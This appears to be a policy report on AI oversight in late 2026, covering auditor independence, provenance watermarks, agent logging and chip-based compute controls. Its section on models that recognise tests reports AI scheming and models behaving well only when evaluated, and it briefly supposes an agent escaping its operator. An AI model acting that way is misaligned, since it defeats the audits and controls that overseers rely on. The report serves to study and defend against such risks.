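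The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the government's Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December each company should form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

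*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that nothing happens to a company that misses these dates. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, either. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a small AAL-1 audit of one model, or by hiring a firm that has never tested a frontier model.

The accord may still have some effect. Trump has called it "morally binding", and a company that visibly breaks a promise to the president takes a political risk. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force is also planning a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents, though its first official meeting discussed no new rules. The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Without a law, the accord's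 effect depends on how much this president and the next one care about it.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for money has a reason not to upset it. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a wider commercial interest in businesses trusting AI.

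METR avoids part of this problem because it relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the October study, though it received free use of Anthropic's models. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't one, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and would lose its access whenever Anthropic chose. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

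METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once, so this criticism goes too far if it means that METR's work is useless. But it is right that METR lacks authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who have legal authority, whereas METR has only Anthropic's permission, which Anthropic is most likely to withdraw when the findings are most damaging.

Some remedies have worked elsewhere. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year experiment (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and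 the factories reduced their pollution.

Measuring smoke is easier than judging whether a model is safe, so the effect might be smaller for AI. But governments could copy the method fairly cheaply by charging each frontier developer a fee and letting a public body choose the auditor. Random assignment would need several qualified auditors, and there are not many yet.

### Too few experts, too many checklists

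A good auditor has to understand how models behave, how attackers work and how companies make decisions. People with those skills can usually earn more at an AI company. They also move between auditing and AI companies. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic and another OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who switch, but long ones could discourage experts from becoming auditors.

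Funding for evaluators is growing, and METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but training people takes longer than raising money. In the meantime, companies may turn to large consulting firms that have many staff but little experience with frontier models. Auditors also become more attractive to thieves as they gain access to more companies. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

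A shortage of experts encourages box-ticking. A less skilled auditor will tend to confirm that a company has a written safety policy, which is much easier than finding out whether the policy works. Fixed checklists do make results comparable between companies, and Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face argued in EconoTimes' report that repeatable tests matter as well as access. But companies can learn to pass any test that never changes, and a checklist written for today's chatbots would miss the main dangers of systems in 2045.

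Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests and change direction when they find something suspicious. One way to give auditors this freedom and still get comparable results would be to reserve part of every audit, perhaps a third of the time, for questions the company does not know in advance.

### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Financial auditors don't have this problem, because accounts don't change when someone reads them.

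Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations of a certain kind, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Auditors will see misbehaviour in only 0.05% of tests. If they run 500 tests, they have a 78% chance of seeing none. They cannot correct for this unless they know how often the model recognises a test, and the model's statements about that may be unreliable.

*OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* describes a 2025 study of scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. A new training method reduced covert actions up to thirtyfold, but the researchers warned that models' awareness of their situation could distort the results. Some of the improvement may have come from models getting better at noticing tests. METR raised a similar concern about Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6,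 according to PulseAugur.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. AI auditors can similarly examine records of real use, or replay real tasks so that the test looks like ordinary work. But reading users' conversations intrudes on their privacy, and a model that would misbehave only when a rare opportunity arose would look normal in ordinary use as well.

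Auditors can also look at how a developer trained the model, since some training could reward a model for hiding bad behaviour. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page calls for outside assessments of training runs. Tools that read a model's internal activity may help too, but they aren't yet reliable enough to establish whether it is hiding bad behaviour. Until they are, an auditor who sees no misbehaviour should report how realistic the tests were and avoid calling the model safe.

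### Would the remedies last?

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A nonprofit body would write standards, subject to government approval, and withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. This would help curb box-ticking and shopping around for lenient auditors. But an AI version would need better protection from political pressure than the PCAOB has had.

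A second overseer would help. Suppose political pressure or industry influence weakens an overseer after 25 years on average, and it takes eight years to recover. It will then be weak about a quarter of the time. If two countries each have an overseer and both re-inspect a sample of the same audits, both overseers will be weak at once only about 6% of the time, provided they fail independently. They often won't, because the same companies lobby both governments and the race for better AI puts pressure on both.

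Auditors' funding and access also need a legal basis. A fee set by law is harder to cut than a yearly grant, and a legal right of access would survive a change of management at the company. EU law already provides such a right for general-purpose models. In the United States, most arrangements made in 2026, including those inside Anthropic and OpenAI, rest on contracts and promises that could end within a year or two.

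The gap in knowledge between auditors and developers may be harder to fix. If AI systems do most AI research in twenty years, human auditors will need AI systems of their own to follow it. Those systems could share blind spots with the models they check, especially if the same few companies make both. Auditors could reduce this risk by using models from several developers and by keeping some checks that people can understand without AI, such as counting chips and measuring electricity use.

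With these protections, auditing could plausibly stay useful for several decades, because auditors can change their methods as the technology changes, whereas a fixed threshold stays the same until someone revises it. Auditing also costs fairly little and is easy to correct. But it does nothing about developers in countries that don't require audits, or about copies of open-weight models.

Even an excellent audit is useful only if someone acts on its findings. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, bank supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The supervisors had legal powers that no AI auditor in the United States has, but they did not force the bank to fix the many weaknesses they had identified before it failed. An audit law would work better if it specified in advance what happens after a serious finding. For example, it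 could require the company to stop using the model internally until the auditors confirm that the problem is fixed.

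## What can provenance tracking do?

Auditors, courts and regulators can act on a harmful output or action only if they know which system it came from. Provenance tracking uses records or marks to show where an output, a model or an agent's action came from. A company can mark a picture as AI-made, an investigator can test whether someone built one model from another, and a platform can log what an agent does for a customer. Marking outputs is the most developed of these methods, and EU law has required it since August 2026.

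### Signed labels on files

The main standard for labelling files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a program creates an image, it calculates a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. It puts the hash and its own name in a record, signs the record with a private key and attaches it to the file. Anyone can check the signature and recalculate the hash. If someone edits the image in software that supports the standard, the software adds another signed record that points back to the first, so the file includes a history of these edits.

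The label is easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and many programs drop it when they save a file. It also proves only who signed the file. In 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon revoked all the certificates it had issued for its signing service. Genuine photographs signed with those certificates also lost their proof.

### Hidden patterns in text

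Plain text can't carry an attached label, so developers put a watermark in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. In a method that researchers published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which of the possible next tokens count as "marked". The software then nudges the model towards those. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the marked tokens and calculate

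z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)),

where *T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number of marked ones and γ is the share expected by chance. The result, *z*, measures how far the count exceeds chance, in standard deviations.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half of which would be marked by chance, and the detector finds 130 marked tokens. Then *z* is 30 / √50, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unwatermarked texts would score that high. If someone rewrites half the text, the expected count drops to 115 and *z* to about 2.1, a score that about one in 60 unwatermarked texts would reach.

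| Length of text | *z* if nobody edits it | *z* if someone rewrites half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 200 tokens | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 800 tokens | 8.5 | 4.2 |

A half-rewritten text therefore has to be four times as long to give the same confidence. The formula also treats each token as an independent coin toss. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a well-designed detector counts each phrase only once.

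Claude's watermark works a little differently. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), it is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method. Google has used this method on Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. A model normally uses a random number to settle close choices between words. Here the software derives that number from the key and the preceding words. Raschka explains that doing this at many positions leaves a statistical pattern. The detector calculates a different score, but text length and rewriting affect detection in the same way.

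The watermark is weak where only one word is correct, as in computer code or the title of a book. If the model had a free choice for only 40 of the 200 tokens in the example, *z* would be about 0.8, which is too low to be evidence of a watermark.

A positive result also shows only that Claude was probably involved, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own drafts could end up with AI-marked text. Anthropic responds that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detectable. A translation does carry the mark, because Claude chooses every word.

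Google DeepMind found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini answers, although some critics had feared that watermarks would make AI writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

### How well marks survive

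Watermarks generally survive copying and light editing but not a determined attacker. For text, the simplest attack is to paraphrase it with a model that doesn't watermark its output. For images, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published UnMarker in 2025, an attack that removes watermarks without access to the detector. After the attack, the detector for the most robust scheme they tested found the mark in only 43% of images. The EU code, published in 2026, acknowledges that no single technique is good enough for most content.

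AI-generated text can lack a provenance mark even if no one has tried to remove it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6, whose text may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes the settings that control randomness.

Attackers can also forge marks. Someone who learns enough about the pattern could put Claude's mark on text that a person wrote, perhaps to discredit a genuine document. Letting everyone use the detector is risky because an attacker could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared or a forgery passed. Anthropic offers the public a free checker for files, but limits its text detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and some companies. Limiting access protects the watermark, but an ordinary reader has to rely on someone else to check a suspicious article.

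### Which model came from which

Suppose a thief steals a model's weights, adjusts them slightly and offers the result under a new name. If investigators can get the new weights, they can compare them directly with the originals. Otherwise they have to compare how the two models behave.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that requires only the ability to send prompts to the models. The tester gives the same prompts to the suspected parent, the suspected copy and several unrelated models, then counts how often the suspected copy's next word matches each other model's. If the suspected copy matches the unrelated models on 40% of 1,000 prompts and the suspected parent on 50%, the gap is about 4.5 standard deviations, which is very unlikely to arise by chance.

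In trials on more than 600 models, the test detected 80–90% of real derivations, and 90–95% of the derivations it reported were real. But the largest of these models had four billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. False positives would also make up a larger share of the results where copies are rare. If 20 of 1,000 models were copies, a test that detects 85% of copies and wrongly flags 5% of independent models would flag 17 copies and 49 independent models.

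A tester can reduce false accusations by demanding stronger evidence and miss fewer copies by using more prompts. Neither helps if the test's assumptions are wrong. A developer can modify a copy so heavily that it no longer behaves like its parent, and two independent models may resemble each other because they learned from much of the same data. A model distilled from another may also behave like the original without containing any of its weights.

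In 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI said that statistical patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model closely matched those of an Alibaba model. Huawei denied having built on another company's model, and the statistics could not show who was right. A match on a lineage test is a good reason to open an investigation, but a court would also want training logs and compute records.

### What an agent did, and for whom

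An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as to send an email or query a database. Outsiders may see only the result, so investigators need to know which agent made the call, who was responsible for it and what it had been told to do.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing models while they are running, based mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them. For example, all four companies link requests to a customer's account, but the account identifies only the paying customer, who may run hundreds of agents.

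Giving each agent its own identifier, like a number plate, would fill this gap. A website could block agents without one, and a company hacked by an agent could report the identifier to the agent's provider. Criminals could omit the identifier or copy another agent's, so each identifier would need a digital signature that other agents could not reproduce.

Anthropic already signs blocks of Claude's reasoning, and Google signs reasoning and tool calls in its Gemini 3 models, so each company can later confirm that nobody has altered them. But a court or a hacked company can't check these signatures without the provider's help. Ansari estimates that a regulator could get other providers to adopt this kind of signature within six to 12 months. Signatures that outsiders can verify need more technical work. A second expert who checked some of Ansari's ratings thought signed tool calls were less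 ready than Ansari did. A certificate tying each output to the exact model and input that produced it may be five to ten years away.

Logs are useful only if they are complete. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) tests a system in which software wrapped around each of an agent's tools sends every call to a separate checker first. The checker makes no decision without a record. The drawback is that the agent has to stop whenever the log breaks. A bank might accept that for large payments, but a hospital might not for an agent that monitors patients.

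Records become harder to follow when one agent gives work to another, which may pass it on to a third. Ansari considered including a method of verifying these chains of delegation, but dropped it because no provider offered it and it had at most one academic source. The lack of such a method will be a serious gap if teams of agents from different companies become common.

How well tracing works also depends heavily on who is trying to avoid it. Ansari considers 12 kinds of adversary, which differ in skill and in whether they develop, run, modify or only use the model. Tracing by account is adequate against two of them, partly adequate against two, inadequate against two and irrelevant to the other six. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

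### The law in December 2026

The EU, China and California all require marks on AI-generated content, but their rules differ.

| Law | In force since | Content covered | Required marks | Duties of online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Text, images, audio and video | Machine-readable marks; visible labels on deepfakes and some text about public affairs | None under this article |
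| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Visible labels in many cases; labels in file metadata | Check metadata and label suspected AI content |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Images, audio and video | Hidden marks; visible labels if the user wants them | From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find |

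The EU originally required every system to comply from 2 August. The Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). It added that common technical standards were still unfinished when the rule took effect.

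Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) set out the details in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Files generally need both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Companies must also offer a way to detect their marks, and by 2 February 2027 they must make their detectors work together, so that readers don't have to try each company's tool.

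The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and xAI were not on the list in September. These four companies still have to mark content from systems they offer in the EU, but they must convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. On its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, the Commission promises a review of the code at least every two years, which should make the code easier to correct than the Act.

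China puts more of the work on platforms. If a platform finds no label in a file's metadata but detects other signs of AI, it must tell readers that AI may have generated the content. This catches some unmarked AI material, but it will also label some human-made work as possibly AI-generated.

California does more about open-weight models. From January 2027, websites that host models for download may not knowingly offer a generative system that leaves out the required marks. A host outside California's jurisdiction can ignore this rule, but many developers rely on a few large American sites.

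None of these laws does much to trace agents. Uuk reports that, according to the Commission's help desk, the AI Act's existing definitions cover agents, and the transparency rules apply if an agent deals with people or generates content. But when an agent deletes a database or moves money, it produces no content to watermark.

### What tracing adds to control

Tracing makes other controls easier to enforce. A court can apply liability law only if the victim can show whose system did the damage. A regulator that suspends a model's licence could use lineage tests to look for products built on that model. If an agent escaped its operator's control and kept working from rented servers, investigators might be able to use its account records and signed tool calls to find where it was running. Someone would still have to shut it down, and by then it might have done great harm.

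Marks may also deter careless or mildly dishonest people, who far outnumber skilled attackers. A student or a small advertising firm probably won't bother to remove a watermark, but a foreign intelligence service will remove it or use a model that never adds one.

Users can easily avoid watermarking with open-weight models because the software that adds the watermark runs on their own computers, where they can change it. People could turn off the watermark in Stable Diffusion, an early open image model, by deleting one line of code. Developers can instead train a model to produce the watermark itself, but further training can weaken it. Under the EU code, open-source developers need only advise users on this issue, by telling them in the documentation not to remove metadata marks. While the code was still a draft, WITNESS (2026), a human rights group, called for stronger requirements for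 open-weight models.

People may wrongly take a missing mark as proof that an image is genuine. Suppose AI makes half of all images online and 60% of those AI images still carry a detectable mark. Then about 29% of unmarked images are AI-made, compared with 50% of all images. A missing mark is therefore some evidence that an image is genuine, but far from proof.

Signing genuine records may be more useful over several decades than marking artificial ones. A news agency or a court has a lasting reason to prove that its photographs are real, while a forger has a reason to remove the mark from a fake. But if people come to distrust everything unsigned, those who can't afford approved equipment or need to stay anonymous will find it harder to be believed.

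### Privacy and anonymous speech

A mark that shows only that AI was involved reveals little about a person. Anthropic says Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. But a watermark can carry a number, and a government could require that number to identify the user's account. The same technology could then trace an anonymous pamphlet to its author.

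Similarly, manufacturers designed many colour laser printers to print tiny yellow dots on every page, encoding the printer's serial number and often the date and time. The dots were meant to catch counterfeiters, but they appeared on everyone's documents, and few owners knew about them until researchers decoded one version in 2005.

Democracies have reasons to protect anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a state ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A law requiring every AI-assisted text to identify its author would also restrict anonymous speech, and would affect more people as writing with AI became normal.

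Logs are more intrusive than marks, because they can contain what people asked and what their agents did. The EU code allows companies to log outputs as an additional way to recognise them, but gives users control over what is stored and requires deletion once the logs have served their purpose. It also states that it creates no general duty to keep users' prompts. Under China's rules, a provider may give a user content without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

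WITNESS had also complained that the draft EU code overlooked privacy in signed metadata, arguing that general data protection law was too unclear to be enough. The final version encourages companies to add more detail about a file's origin but leave out sensitive information. That matters to someone who films police violence and needs to prove the video is real without revealing who made it.

### Records that still work in fifty years

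Most logs are kept for much less time than that. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its own for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. These limits are sensible for ordinary conversations but too short for investigating a harm that appears years later. One compromise would be to keep long-term records of only a few important things, such as which model each new model was built from, serious incidents, and agents' actions in places like power grids and banks.

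An archive can also prove that a record existed without storing its contents centrally. The company keeps the record and gives the archive only its hash. If a court later orders the company to produce the record, anyone can check it against the hash. The archive can chain the hashes, so that changing an old entry would change every later one, and publish the latest hash somewhere hard to alter. From 1995 the American company Surety did this by printing a hash every week in the *New York Times*. A forger would have had to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world. A company could still destroy its own embarrassing records, so important ones need a second custodian.

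A signing certificate usually expires within a few years. To keep signatures verifiable after that, the archive must store the signed file with the certificate, evidence that nobody had revoked the certificate at the time of signing, and a trusted timestamp showing when the company signed. It also has to renew the signatures before the cryptography behind them fails. The private key should not go into the archive, because anyone who obtained it could sign forgeries.

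Watermarks are harder to preserve because the detector needs both the secret key and the exact rules the model used to split text into tokens. If the key leaks, the watermark becomes easy to forge. The EU code partly addresses the preservation problem. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise the old marks, and if the company closes, it must make its detector available to the authorities. Users can also ask for a signed and dated detection result, which remains useful even if the detector later disappears.

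Old keys also accumulate. If 100 companies each change their key once a year, an archive will hold 5,000 keys after fifty years. Testing a 200-token text against all of them, with a false alarm rate of one in 90,000 for each, gives about a 5% chance that an innocent text matches at least one. Getting back to one in 90,000 overall would require a *z* of about 5.9, and therefore texts about twice as long. Companies could limit this buildup by changing keys less often, but then each leak would expose more years of text.

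An archive should check a sample of its oldest records every few years. A missing key or an unreadable file format is much easier to fix while the people who built the system are still around.

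## Can rules be enforced through AI chips?

Chips are easier to track than a model's weights because officials can count them and nobody can copy one over the internet. They also come from only a few manufacturers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that in 2023 the world had fewer than two dozen factories for fairly advanced chips, and that TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated production of the most advanced ones. A rule that binds these manufacturers and chip designers such as Nvidia therefore reaches nearly every frontier developer.

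Ansari rates 20 ways of using chips to enforce rules. These are the main ones:

| Mechanism | What it does | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records and physical inspections | Show who rents chips and whether the chips are where they should be | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Records each chip's owner and location | Near-term |
| Location check | Tests whether a chip is close to a trusted server | Near-term |
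| Metering | Counts the operations a chip performs | Needs research |
| Workload attestation | Proves to an outsider what the chips ran | Needs research |
| On-chip licence | Stops a chip that lacks recent permission | Needs research |
| Remote disablement | Lets an authority slow or stop chips by withholding permission | Needs research; politically speculative |
| Joint control | Starts a large training run only if several parties sign | Speculative |

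The chip-based measures that are ready now mostly let officials see what is happening, while those that could stop a training run automatically still need years of work.

### Records and registries

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they need this for billing. Researchers have built software that uses data on power and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. A customer can also divide a training run among several providers. Ansari cites a RAND model in which the developer of BLOOM, an early open language model, could have hidden its training by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. Providers could detect this by pooling their records, but their customers would lose some privacy.

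A registry would give every advanced chip a number and record its owner and location from manufacture to disposal. Owners can lie to a registry, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that officials pick registered chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If a company has secretly sold 5% of its chips, a request for 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one it no longer has. The burden on honest owners would be small, since data centres already replace chips that fail.

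Physical inspections can fail if inspectors only read labels. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already left for China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works.

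### Where is the chip?

A chip can show roughly where it is by replying quickly to a trusted server. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

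An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The time limit is hard to choose because ordinary internet routes are indirect. The server has to allow some extra time, and a smuggler with a fast private line could use it to make a distant chip look close. A smuggler could also take control of the trusted server, or extract a chip's key and have another computer answer. A chip boxed in a warehouse can't answer at all.

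Still, tracking chips' locations is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. Nvidia already has a similar system, Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In late November Nvidia announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The system covers a small part of the millions of AI chips Nvidia has sold, and a smuggler will not install the software. But if a chip stops reporting its location, Nvidia at least knows where to start investigating.

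### What is the chip doing?

Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is being used for. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software may be able to interfere with them. The counters could help a regulator check a cooperative company, but not a dishonest one.

The H100 can also sign a statement about the software it is running, using a key that Nvidia builds into the chip. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that it ran a safety test or stayed under a compute limit, without revealing the model. Ansari finds that the technology is better suited to checking a single chip than to checking frontier training runs, which use thousands of chips.

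### How a chip would refuse a training run

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more ambitious design called flexHEG. Suppose a group of governments forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence. A developer with 50,000 H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, would reach that limit in about two months. FlexHEG versions of those chips could enforce the rule as follows:

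1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor.
2. The governments sign the rule with their private keys. Each guarantee processor checks the signatures and installs the rule.
3. When training starts, the processors identify one another cryptographically and add up the operations that all 50,000 chips have spent on the model.
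4. Before the total reaches 10^26, the processors check for an unexpired licence with the right signatures.
5. If there is none, they block further training. They also release the half-trained model only in encrypted form, so that the developer cannot finish it on ordinary chips.

If the developer breaks open a chip's enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the chip's keys and can permanently disable it. Disconnecting the chips from the internet would not let the developer evade the rules for long, because the governments could require a software update every three months, for example, and a chip that missed one would stop working.

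The third step is probably the hardest. The processors have to identify which calculations belong to the same model, but a developer could disguise one large run as many small ones or train several models and merge them. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security and support only simpler rules.

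A cruder design requires a chip to have a licence to keep working, whatever it is computing. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes placing thousands of small circuits across each chip, each controlling a minor but essential function. A circuit generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the licensing authority, which signs it and returns it as a licence. The number changes every time, so nobody can reuse an old licence. Each licence adds to the circuit's allowance, each operation uses some of it up, and at zero the circuit stops working. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

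The chip stops when it receives no licence, so the authority doesn't have to find a stolen chip or send it a signal to shut it down. But the authority cannot tell from these circuits whether the chip is training a dangerous model or analysing hospital scans.

### The chips already sold

Suppose the number of AI chips doubles every year and every new chip has these controls from now on. After five years, chips without controls make up 1/2^5 of the total, or about 3%. However, there are still as many of them as on the first day, and better algorithms let each one do more. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the figures look like this:

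| Years from the start | Share of chips without controls | What those chips can do, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1× |
| 1 | 50% | 3× |
| 3 | 12.5% | 27× |
| 5 | 3.1% | 243× |

The falling share matters if the main danger comes from the most capable models, since 3% of the world's chips cannot match the other 97%. It matters less if the danger comes from a fixed capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

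Old chips do not wear out fast enough to solve the problem. A study that Avellar and Grunewald cite found that operators at one US supercomputing centre replaced only about 0.45% of such chips a year. At that rate, 98% would still work after five years. Owners usually retire chips sooner because newer ones use less electricity, but anyone trying to avoid a licence would have a reason to buy the old ones.

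Manufacturers may also refuse to take part. If 10% of new chips came from companies outside the scheme, about 13% of all chips would lack controls after five years, and most of those would be new.

Metering has not yet been developed. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide adoption another four years, so metering would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, at the threefold annual rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take between 1.5 × 10^22 and 2.4 × 10^23, which between 15 and 230 of today's H100s could perform in a month. The rate is uncertain, and small training runs may benefit less from new methods. But if it is roughly right, on-chip controls could limit who builds the frontier models of 2034 but would come too late to limit who reproduces those of 2026.

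Updating old chips would help a little, but the owners who most need watching are the least likely to install an update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a licence system that manufacturers could ideally add to already-sold chips through a firmware update, a change to the chip's built-in software. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), engineers might retrofit some flexHEG features too, but older chips would run for years with few or no guarantees.

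### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Neither its lack of revenue nor its ownership concerned Nvidia when it first reviewed Megaspeed as a customer, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because, during inspections, "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, described a halt in October 2025, according to EconoTimes'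 *Nvidia Executives Give Conflicting Accounts of Megaspeed Sales Halt* (2026).

None of this proves that Megaspeed diverted chips. Huang said he believed it had not, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) noted just before the hearings that public records did not establish any illegal diversion to China.

Even on Nvidia's account, though, the case exposes a weakness, because the company checking the customer was also profiting from the sales. Nvidia may not have told the regulator when the customer resisted. The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026) reports that Huang could not immediately say whether it had. A simple remedy would be to require sellers to report, within a few days, any customer who refuses an inspection.

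The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, has a fairly small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027. In its report on the sales halt, EconoTimes mentions charges over the alleged diversion of more than $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, over five times that request.

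### Renting instead of smuggling

A Chinese company that can rent a chip in Malaysia does not need to smuggle one. A location check would not detect this remote use, because the chip is where its owner says it is. In his opening statement, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

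A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this gap by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies ("BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...", Morrison Foerster, November 2026). The rule could have a large effect. "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (Business Times, November 2026) reports that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi-K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. That figure came from unnamed sources, and Chinese companies have an interest in making the rule look harmful.

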